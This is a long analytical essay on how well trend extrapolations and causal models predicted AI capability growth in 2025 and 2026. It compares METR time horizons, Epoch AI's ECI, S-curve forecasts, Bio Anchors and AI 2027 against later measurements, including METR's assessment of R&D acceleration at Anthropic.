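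To get a time horizon, the author used the slope of Anthropic's trend instead of the difference between the scores. Anthropic estimated that if the trend had changed at Claude Opus 4.6, growth had gone from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times as fast. The author assumed that the horizon had been doubling every three months, and divided this by 4.28 to get 0.7 months. The two months between the two systems then contain 2.86 doublings:

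$$12 \text{ hours} \times 2^{2.86} \approx 87 \text{ hours}$$

METR's estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The author later added this estimate below the post. The forecast of 87 hours is well above that interval.

The slope caused much of the error. Growth of 67.4 points a year adds 11 points in two months, but the graphs show a gain of only 7 or 8. The table compares the post's method with conversions that use the gain itself. The last two rows use the rate from when Epoch AI launched the index, about 5 points per doubling.

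| Conversion | Doublings | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the trend after Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.86 | 87 hours |
| Gain equal to six months of earlier progress, doubling every three months | 2.0 | 48 hours |
| 8 points at 5 points per doubling | 1.6 | 36 hours |
| 7 points at 5 points per doubling | 1.4 | 32 hours |

The last three predictions are all inside METR's interval. The 80% horizon, which METR can measure better because it is shorter, rose from 1 hour 10 minutes to 3 hours 6 minutes, which is also 1.4 doublings. The conversion from score to horizon may therefore have worked, although this is only one system and the 5-point rate describes the 50% horizon. The error came from treating one system's jump as a new trend and then using that trend to measure the same jump.

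Even the 87-hour figure isn't quite refuted. The version Anthropic announced in April may have been better than the one METR tested in March, and only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

### Why a real cause can predict poorly

More training compute does make models better, but it was a weak predictor in the backtest, partly because scores also depend on other things. Pimpale and colleagues counted only the compute for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. They left out later training, which turns the raw model into a useful assistant, and the compute a model uses while answering. The scaffold matters too. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33% to 62.2% with a better scaffold and the same training compute.

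Pimpale and colleagues warned that models which reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1, could make their forecasts too low. Such reasoning may have contributed to the misses on Cybench and RE-Bench. Their date-based forecast didn't account for it either, but a date-based trend fitted to newer models would have picked up some of its effect without anyone measuring it.

Better algorithms cause a further problem. In the compute equation from Ho and colleagues, the return to compute is about 0.168 and better algorithms add about 0.297 a year. Suppose that compute quadruples every year and a forecaster fits capability to compute alone. The fitted slope then combines both effects:

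$$0.168 + \frac{0.297}{\log 4} \approx 0.382$$

This estimate of 0.53 is more than twice the true effect of quadrupling compute, which is 0.23. As long as compute keeps quadrupling every year, the forecaster still correctly predicts a gain of 0.53 units a year. But if a developer releases a model with the same compute a year later, the forecaster predicts no gain, while the equation gives 0.30. And if a developer trains two models in the same month, one with four times the compute of the other, the forecaster predicts a difference of 0.53 instead of 0.23. A forecast based only on release date would predict no difference between those two models.

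A forecaster could avoid both errors by using compute and the date together, with the date standing in for better algorithms. None of the six methods did this, so the backtest compares two single predictors. That compute alone did worse isn't evidence against a causal model that also includes algorithms. In 2024, Felipe Maia Polo and others published Sloth, a method that estimates how efficiently each family of models uses its compute, to allow for differences in algorithms. It works only once smaller models from the same family are available, so it can't predict scores for a family that doesn't exist yet.

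Live forecasts face a more basic obstacle because most developers of frontier models no longer disclose their training compute. Pimpale and colleagues therefore dropped compute from their forecasts for January 2026. Their backtest did supply the later models' compute, but the date still predicted the frontier at least as well as compute did in two of the three comparisons.

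## Forecasts that the curve would bend, against what followed

A forecast based on the date also needs a shape for the trend, such as a straight line or an S-curve. In early 2026 some forecasters expected METR's time horizons to level off or grow more slowly, and new systems tested several of those forecasts within months.

### An S-curve that turned in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published the most explicit forecast of a slowdown. They took METR's horizons for 15 record-setting systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and fitted

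$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

where $d$ is the release date, $\gamma$ is the ceiling, and the two $\delta$s set the speed and timing of the rise. Such a curve is steepest at its turning point, which they put at 6 June 2025. On this account the slowdown had already begun.

An S-curve is at exactly half its ceiling at its inflection point. On the tasks METR used at the time, o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August, so the curve must have been at about 120 minutes in early June. If the inflection point was then, the ceiling would be about four hours.

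Ge and colleagues also built a model with two parts:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here $b$ is base ability, which comes mainly from larger models and more data, and $r$ is the gain from training a system to reason at length before it answers, so $r$ is zero for systems without such training. In the preferred version, both $b$ and $r$ follow S-curves. Base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

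When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. An S-curve grows exponentially well before its turning point and barely grows well after it. If each new technology takes off just as the previous one levels off, the product of their curves can look roughly exponential until the last technology passes its turning point. Anyone who extrapolates the exponential is then assuming another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues leave it to experts in the field to judge whether one is coming. Their model has a causal story, but its only inputs are the release date and whether the system reasons, so it can't forecast the next breakthrough.

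### Squared errors in minutes

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error in minutes, on the same 15 systems that they had used for fitting.

| Curve | Mean squared error | What the fitting procedure optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | squared error in minutes |
| Two-part model, S-curves | 204 | the likelihood of each pass and failure |
| METR's exponential | 340 | squared error in the logarithm |
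| Two-part model, flexible splines | 512 | the likelihood of each pass and failure |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 | the likelihood of each pass and failure |

This comparison favours the single S-curve because only that curve was fitted to the measure used for scoring. An exponential fitted to the same measure, minutes, would have scored better than 340.

Measuring errors in squared minutes also gives the latest systems nearly all the weight. An error of 10% on GPT-5's 138 minutes adds 190 to the sum of squares. A forecast for GPT-2 that is ten times too high misses by 18 seconds and adds 0.09. The squared errors of METR's exponential sum to about 5,100 over the 15 systems, which is what a single miss of 71 minutes would add. If errors were measured in logarithms, the tenfold miss on GPT-2 would count for far more than the 10% miss on GPT-5.

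The last row shows that these numbers are little evidence about the curve's shape. With $\gamma_2$ close to zero, the two-part model with exponentials is an exponential, so it could have come close to METR's score of 340. Its error is eight times larger because the fitting procedure was optimising something else.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the curves were fitted with different loss functions, and they note that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's line. They say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast, consider continued exponential growth plausible, and want later data used to judge which curve forecast better. A version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a bolder title but keeps the disclaimer and calls for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts.

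### Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

METR had published a horizon above the four-hour ceiling before the preprint came out. According to its update log, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, and Cotra gives the model's horizon at that time as about five hours. Ge and colleagues' data end just before that model.

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the model's corrected horizon as 11 hours 59 minutes. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer on METR's revised suite. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives 6.2 hours.

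All but the lowest of METR's four estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 are above 6.2 hours. The evidence is clearer for Mythos Preview, because even the lower end of METR's 95% interval is above the adjusted ceiling. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives that lower end as 8.5 hours.

All the forecasts in the next table start from GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes. The S-curve is reconstructed from its turning point and the adjusted ceiling. The misses for Mythos Preview use METR's lower estimate of 16 hours, so they are minimum values.

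| Forecast | Claude Opus 4.6 (minutes) | Miss (doublings) | Mythos Preview (minutes) | Miss (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 285 | 1.3 too low | 303 | 1.7 too low |
| Doubling every 207 days | 394 | 0.9 too low | 483 | 1.0 too low |
| Doubling every 4 months | 602 | 0.3 too low | 851 | 0.2 too low |
| METR's estimate | 719 | | at least 960 | |

The S-curve did worst both times, but METR's long-run exponential also fell well short. In February the two forecasts differed by less than half a doubling, which is about the size of the quarterly shock assumed earlier. The new systems contradict the S-curve's ceiling more clearly than its forecast for any one date. Astral Codex Ten put this curve first in its list of S-curves that bent too early.

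Part of the apparent slowdown came from the old task suite. Between o3 and GPT-5, the horizon rose by 0.33 doublings on that suite, or one doubling every eleven months, but by 0.82 doublings on the revised suite, or one every four and a half months. METR had released the revised suite less than two weeks before the preprint's date.

A slowdown is even less plausible because the doublings were not equally difficult. Time horizons grew from 3.6 minutes for GPT-4 in November 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 117 days. Much of that growth was in the range that Nguyen and Fithian identified as easy. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, each doubling took about 97 days, although these later doublings should have been harder.

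Neither system tests the levelling-off that the two-part model predicts, because it starts only after July 2026. Until then, the model has the same errors as METR's line. But a plateau in the autumn would be surprising, because the ECI frontier was still rising in September.

### Forecasters who expected slower growth

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them for the longest 80% time horizon that any system would reach by the end of the year. METR's longest value when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The table shows the median forecasts from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and the doubling times calculated from them.

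| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months |

METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days would also give 3.5 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that METR's 80% horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, and that pace would give 6 hours. The experts and superforecasters expected a return to the old trend, whether or not they did this calculation.

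On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimated time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That was above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two medians. At one doubling every 4.2 months, the frontier would reach 3.5 hours in about three weeks. The other two medians could prove right only if progress nearly stopped for the rest of the year.

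The panel's forecasts for later years imply a much larger slowdown. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. From 1.5 hours, eight hours is 2.4 doublings away. Even at METR's long-run rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027, and at the faster rate it would do so in February 2027. For it to take until mid-2030, the horizon would have to double only about every 21 months on average. These forecasts can't be scored yet, but METR's data so far don't show the slowdown they require.

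Forecasters made a similar error a few years earlier. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions of the best scores on four benchmarks in each of the following years. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score was about 7% when the forecasts were made. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, and it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, they expected 57.1% and the outcome was 67.5%. They overestimated progress on image classifiers under deliberate attack, expecting 70.4% when the best system reached 66.6%.

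### The 80% horizon of Mythos Preview

Some sources predicted a much longer 80% horizon for Mythos Preview than METR later measured. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used the relation between Anthropic's own ECI scores and METR's horizons for earlier systems to predict 5.5 hours at 80% success and 40.3 hours at 50%. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used the same relation and gives about 6 hours at 80%.

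| Figure | Kind | 80% horizon | Error (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute | measurement | 3 h 6 min | |
| AB Statistical Consulting | prediction | 5.5 hours | 0.8 too high |
| Todd | prediction | about 6 hours | 1.0 too high |

The relation had fitted past 50% horizons with an $R^2$ above 0.99, but its forecast of the next system's 80% horizon was off by nearly a factor of two. Its forecast of 40 hours for that system's 50% horizon is within METR's wide interval.

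Part of the gap may be because METR tested an early version. Alexander Barry, a statistician who has worked with METR, says in a forum comment that this version seems notably weaker than the one Anthropic launched on 7 April. AISI also got better cyber results from a later version.

METR also found that reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve raise the 80% horizons of recent systems by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%. Doubling 3 hours 6 minutes would give 6 hours 12 minutes, which is more than either prediction. But the predictions were for METR's standard method, and the panel's question also used METR's published values, so 3 hours 6 minutes is the right figure for scoring both.

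Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, prefers higher success rates for another reason. He considers 50% a low bar and says METR's tasks would leave plenty of headroom if METR required 80% or 95% success. He is right about Mythos Preview at 80%, since the suite extends to 30-hour tasks. But that headroom doesn't imply a slowdown, because METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. Marcus also argues that few processes keep doubling indefinitely, and names energy, chips and the limits of automatic checking as possible constraints on AI. He doesn't say when or at what level the trend will end, so no measurement in 2026 could contradict this argument.

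### A straight line that was too slow

Extrapolation can underestimate progress even when the forecaster doesn't expect the curve to bend. AISI tests AI systems on cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and estimates an 80% time horizon in nearly the same way as METR. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

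AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, a cyber horizon of 16 minutes. If that horizon had doubled every 8 months, it would have reached 27 minutes by the launch of Mythos Preview the following April. If it had doubled every 4.7 months, it would have reached 40 minutes. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt.

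AISI had checked that the 4.7-month estimate didn't depend on any one system. Leaving out each system in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range shows how well the past systems agree with one another but not whether the trend will continue, and the next two systems were well above the trend.

AISI describes the exponential as a summary of past results, not a prediction. It doesn't know whether the two systems began a faster trend or were an isolated jump. Its longest task takes a person 12 hours, so when success rates are near 100%, it can set almost no upper limit on the horizon. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, the systems succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

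### Five straight lines to September 2026

The ECI is a cleaner test of straight-line extrapolation because it has no comparable ceiling. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, has a score of 150 by convention. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 167. The table extrapolates from GPT-5's score using the average slope since each of several earlier dates. Three of those slopes start from Epoch AI's published scores for GPT-4 (125.8), o1-mini (136.6) and o1 (142.7).

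| Slope measured since | Points a year, up to GPT-5 | Forecast for GPT-6 Astra | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (no change) | 0 | 150 | 17 too low |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 10.1 | 161 | 6 too low |
| April 2024 | about 17 | 168 | 1 too high |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 14.8 | 166 | 1 too low |
| o1, December 2024 | 11.5 | 162 | 5 too low |

These forecasts all use the same method and end at the same system, so their errors range from one point to six only because their windows differ. Preferring recent data wouldn't have solved the problem, since the shortest window did almost as badly as the longest. At about 15 points a year, an error of six points is nearly five months of progress.

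Measurement error also affects the forecast. Epoch AI gives o1-mini a 90% interval of about 133 to 138, and moving the starting point from one end of that interval to the other changes the forecast from 170 to 164.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a break in the trend to April 2024, with growth about 90% faster afterwards. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Frontier AI Capability Growth Has Nearly Doubled in Pace Since Early 2024* puts the rate at roughly 8.2 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it. April 2024 looks like the right place to start because of this break, which Epoch AI found in data that run at least to November 2025. A forecaster choosing that month on GPT-5's release date would therefore have needed another reason. Nobody could have made any of these forecasts that day, because Epoch AI launched the index later in 2025 and used GPT-5 to fix its scale.

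From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the frontier rose on the ECI by about 16 points a year, close to its pace since April 2024. Thirteen months is a short period, but a forecaster who expected the ECI to flatten during it would have been wrong.

### Detecting a bend and predicting one

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the second version of WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. It compared eight curves on each measure, including a single straight line, a line with an automatically chosen break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning systems, and several curves that bend upwards, one of which reaches infinity at a finite date.

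Epoch AI backtested the curves from a series of forecast dates and measured their errors over the next six months. The pair of lines did best on three of the four measures. The reasoning systems started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the upward-bending curves were nearly as accurate, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

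WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Systems taking this benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on these conditions in training. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, which are easy to train on because a computer can check the answers. So the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

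None of the eight curves is an S-curve, so Epoch AI didn't test Ge and colleagues' hypothesis directly. A marked slowdown should still have shown up in the results, because the upward-bending curves would have forecast too high and been less accurate than the single line or the line with a break.

Epoch AI still chose the curves with hindsight, in April 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning systems had mattered. In mid-2024 no such system had a public score, so the pair of lines would have been a single line that forecast no acceleration. A forecaster could estimate the second line only after several reasoning systems had appeared. The test therefore shows how to recognise this break once it has happened, but not how to anticipate it.

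Even after a trend accelerates, the change takes time to detect. With slopes of 8.2 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, the frontier is less than four points above the old line six months later, while the 90% interval for o1-mini alone is five points wide. The date of the break is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that METR's series accelerated by 40% in October 2024, whereas the ECI accelerated by 90% six months earlier.

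A forecaster who reacts faster will see some breaks that aren't there. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview looked like a break in the trend. Todd thought it more likely that the jump was a fluke, that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, or that Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of training compute, which it couldn't keep increasing at that rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* instead used Anthropic's estimates that progress since Claude Opus 4.6 was 1.86 to 4.28 times as fast as before.

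GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 is only a rough check on that range, because Astra comes from another developer and Anthropic's scale isn't identical to Epoch AI's. Starting from about 152 for Claude Opus 4.6, the old pace would give 161 in early September, the lower estimate 169 and the upper estimate 191. The upper estimate, which produced the forecast of an 87-hour horizon, was therefore 24 points too high. The no-change forecast from GPT-5 missed Astra's score by less, even though it covered nearly twice as long a period.

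## Whether causal models foresaw the pace of 2025 and 2026

The pair of lines that won Epoch AI's comparison could describe the acceleration of 2024 only after it had happened. A causal model could in principle predict such a change in advance, because it includes factors that cause the pace to change. Forecasters published several causal models before the events they tried to predict, so their forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

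### Bio Anchors

The best-known early model comes from a 2020 draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The report estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She first estimated how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody could measure this, so she used biology as a guide. Her lowest estimate was the computation that a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, roughly $10^{24}$ operations. Her highest, roughly $10^{41}$, was the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution. She gave most weight to three estimates in between, which assume a model about as powerful as the brain and scale up the training that neural networks usually need.

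She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast budgets would grow and how fast better algorithms would reduce the requirement. If the requirement is $G$ times what developers can afford today, the wait in years is

$$\text{wait} = \frac{\log G}{\log g_c + \log g_s + \log g_a}$$

where $g_c$, $g_s$ and $g_a$ are the yearly growth factors of computing per dollar, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

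In a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander traced most of the report's error to algorithmic progress, $g_a$ in this formula. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two or three years, an efficiency gain of about 30% a year. To see the effect of that assumption, suppose $G$ is ten billion, computing per dollar doubles every two and a half years, and budgets double every two years.

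| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Wait from 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1.32 times (halving every 2.5 years) | 26 years |
| 3 times | 13 years |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 10 years |

Nobody can score the 2050 median yet, because transformative AI in Cotra's sense hasn't arrived, but Alexander could check the inputs. The equation was reasonable, yet it gave a date that few forecasters now defend, because one of its growth rates was far too low. That rate was also the hardest to measure, and Ho and colleagues' very wide range shows that it was still hard to measure five years later.

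### AI 2027 and its critics

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. A supporting timelines forecast by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. The first extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length such a system would need. The second estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, then added time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work. In both methods, progress sped up as AI systems improved and contributed more to research.

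A pseudonymous physicist, titotal, published a long critique of this model in June 2025. Much of it was about the version of the time-horizon curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $d$ months, $n$ doublings take

$$10\,d\,\big(1 - 0.9^{\,n}\big)$$

months, and however large $n$ is, the total stays below $10d$. As titotal pointed out, this makes the starting point almost irrelevant. Going from a horizon of 60 minutes to one working month takes 7.4 doublings, or 38 months if the first takes seven. A system that starts at one second, 3,600 times worse, gets there after 61 months. With constant doublings it would be 83 months behind, and here it is 23 months behind. No starting point, however low, could cost more than 32.

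Extended backwards, the curve puts GPT-2's two-second time horizon about 12 years before Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute one, because each earlier doubling takes longer. The real gap was six years. Assuming a first doubling of four months reduces the predicted gap to seven years, so the mismatch is much less serious for someone who believes the faster recent pace. More broadly, titotal complained that the model had many free parameters and only about a dozen systems to fit them to, so the modellers' judgement determined the result, while the simulation made it look like an inference from data.

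Lifland accepted that the model contained mistakes and revised it, but he defended the shape of the curve. A person with enough time can finish a task of almost any length, so an AI system that matches people at every length has an unlimited horizon. If such a system ever arrives, the trend must bend upwards before then. This is a good argument that doublings at a constant rate can't continue all the way to such a system, but it doesn't establish when the bend starts or justify choosing 10% over 2% or 20%.

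METR's later data don't settle the matter either. The time horizon doubled about every 117 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every 97 days from there to Claude Opus 4.6. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the second figure would have been about 78 days, so the observed speed-up is roughly half the predicted one. If METR uses only its private tasks to estimate Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, the later doublings took 122 days each and there was no speed-up.

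### How the scenario's pace was graded

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that progress in 2025, on the quantities it could measure, was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Its later estimates were 75% and then 70% to 90%.

A grade of 65% means that progress in the scenario was about 1.5 times as fast as actual progress. The same grading works for trend lines. METR's time horizon doubled 2.4 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, a period that covers most of 2025.

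| Forecast | Ratio of forecast pace to actual pace | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, grade of 65% | 1.5 | too fast |
| AI 2027, grade of 75% | 1.3 | too fast |
| Doubling every 207 days | 0.55 | too slow by a factor of 1.8 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 0.93 | too slow by a factor of 1.1 |

The scenario did better than METR's main trend line but worse than the faster one that METR had mentioned with low confidence. The faster line has one parameter and doesn't model why AI improves. The comparison is rough, because the AI Futures Project graded many quantities and the last two rows use only one.

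The scenario was also faster than its authors' central forecast. "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published," Kokotajlo wrote in a post quoted in The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. The grades therefore measure how closely events matched a fast scenario, not whether the forecasters gave it the right probability.

### Revised later, then earlier

Those probabilities changed several times in twenty months. The milestones in the table differ. A superhuman AI researcher replaces a company's researchers as well as its programmers, so it should arrive later than an Automated Coder.

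| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | superhuman coder in January 2027, with median parameters |
| December 2025 | superhuman coder in December 2031, with median parameters |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, previously late 2029) |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier than before |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

In January 2026 Kokotajlo said that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario. The December revision, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, had lowered the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all of the coding. Ten months after that revision, METR found that this speed-up was high at Anthropic, so the model included the right mechanism but the revision had weakened it.

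They had begun to correct this before METR reported. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's forecast moved forward by about as much as Kokotajlo's. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend bends upwards.

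The modellers preferred to extrapolate coding uplift instead. If AI makes programmers $u$ times as fast, they estimate how long $u - 1$ takes to double and extrapolate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Suppose programmers are 1.5 times as fast with AI, so that $u - 1$ is 0.5, and the target is a tenfold speed-up. The target is then 4.2 doublings away, or 3.2 if the true uplift today is 2. With one doubling every six months, that error in today's uplift moves the date by half a year, whereas the bend in the time-horizon trend could move it by two decades. But the model has become a trend extrapolation of a different series, one with very few good measurements.

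### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the closest thing to such a measurement. METR's researchers worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw the scores of unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the main findings at length.

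Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the AECI, includes models that the company hasn't released. METR estimated that since October 2025 the AECI had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

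The estimate depends on the newest models. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because METR added models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, whose training finished between July and October. According to the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and benchmarks and without certain models, and almost every version showed a rough doubling of the pace.

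METR was less sure about the cause. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, and it thought AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate. AI would account for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, so its contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

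Some of the public evidence for the 80% is weak. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because a person's speedup can differ from the whole company's.

Even if the answers were accurate, a twelvefold gain for each researcher would do much less for progress as a whole. In Kwa's eight-parameter model, with $a = 0.2$, twelve times as much labour multiplies research output by

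$$12^{0.2} \approx 1.64$$

because experiments still need compute. Kwa assumes that algorithms normally improve fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, and only the first of these speeds up. Total progress in effective compute would then be 1.4 times as fast. To reach 1.7, the labour multiplier would have to be above 40. So if METR's central estimate is right, either people gain more from extra labour than $a = 0.2$ allows, or AI also helps in ways that this model leaves out, such as better choice of experiments. The calculation treats the staff as having had no help from AI before October 2025, which is nearly but not quite true.

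The timing is better evidence, because the AECI steepened in about October 2025, when Claude had become able to write code on its own for hours. Infrequent boosts, such as a burst of hiring or a single breakthrough, could have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they explained why it had lasted a year. METR still thinks causes other than AI played a large role at the beginning.

### The redacted evidence

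Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Readers can see what METR concluded and how confident it was, but can't repeat its reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) replied that the assessment "is missing too much", and Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

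METR has a record of disagreeing with Anthropic on this subject, which makes its assessment harder to dismiss as a favour to its host. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked a large acceleration before full automation. Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to 80,000 Hours. That is less than 2, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public version understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a later filing for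 its stock-market listing, Anthropic reported that it had crossed its line of two years' progress in one.

METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, compute and data, and saw none likely to prevent further progress within 12 months. Causal models are very sensitive to bottlenecks, because a bottleneck makes a feedback loop fade instead of accelerate. But METR's view changed several times as more data came in, and it has little confidence in the result.

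### A four per cent event

The AI Futures Project responded to METR's assessment five days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had previously been around 2030. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029.

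The forecasters called the acceleration very unexpected. In another post, Mowshowitz writes that Kokotajlo had given what happened only about a 4% chance, and that the forecasters had expected the trends to slow down if anything. So the forecasters who had thought hardest about research feedback were as surprised by its strength as anyone. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who also takes this feedback seriously, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

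Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough idea of whether a trend line would have done worse than 4%. Anthropic's index had been rising by about 15.7 points a year, so a pace 1.9 times as fast adds 14 points more than the trend over a year. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, that is a forecast error of 2.8 doublings.

| Error band for a drift forecast one year ahead | Standard deviation (doublings) | Chance of a surprise this large or larger |
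|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks of half a doubling a quarter, eight quarters of data | 1.2 | 1% |
| The same, corrected for correlated shocks and for estimating their size | 1.8 | 6% |

A forecaster with no theory of AI research could have extrapolated a straight line with a realistic error band and given the acceleration a probability between 1% and 6%. The shock size is an assumption, and Kokotajlo's published 4%, which came from a detailed causal model, may refer to a somewhat different event. But 4% falls within the range from simple extrapolation, and a single outcome can't show whether 4% or 6% was the better forecast.

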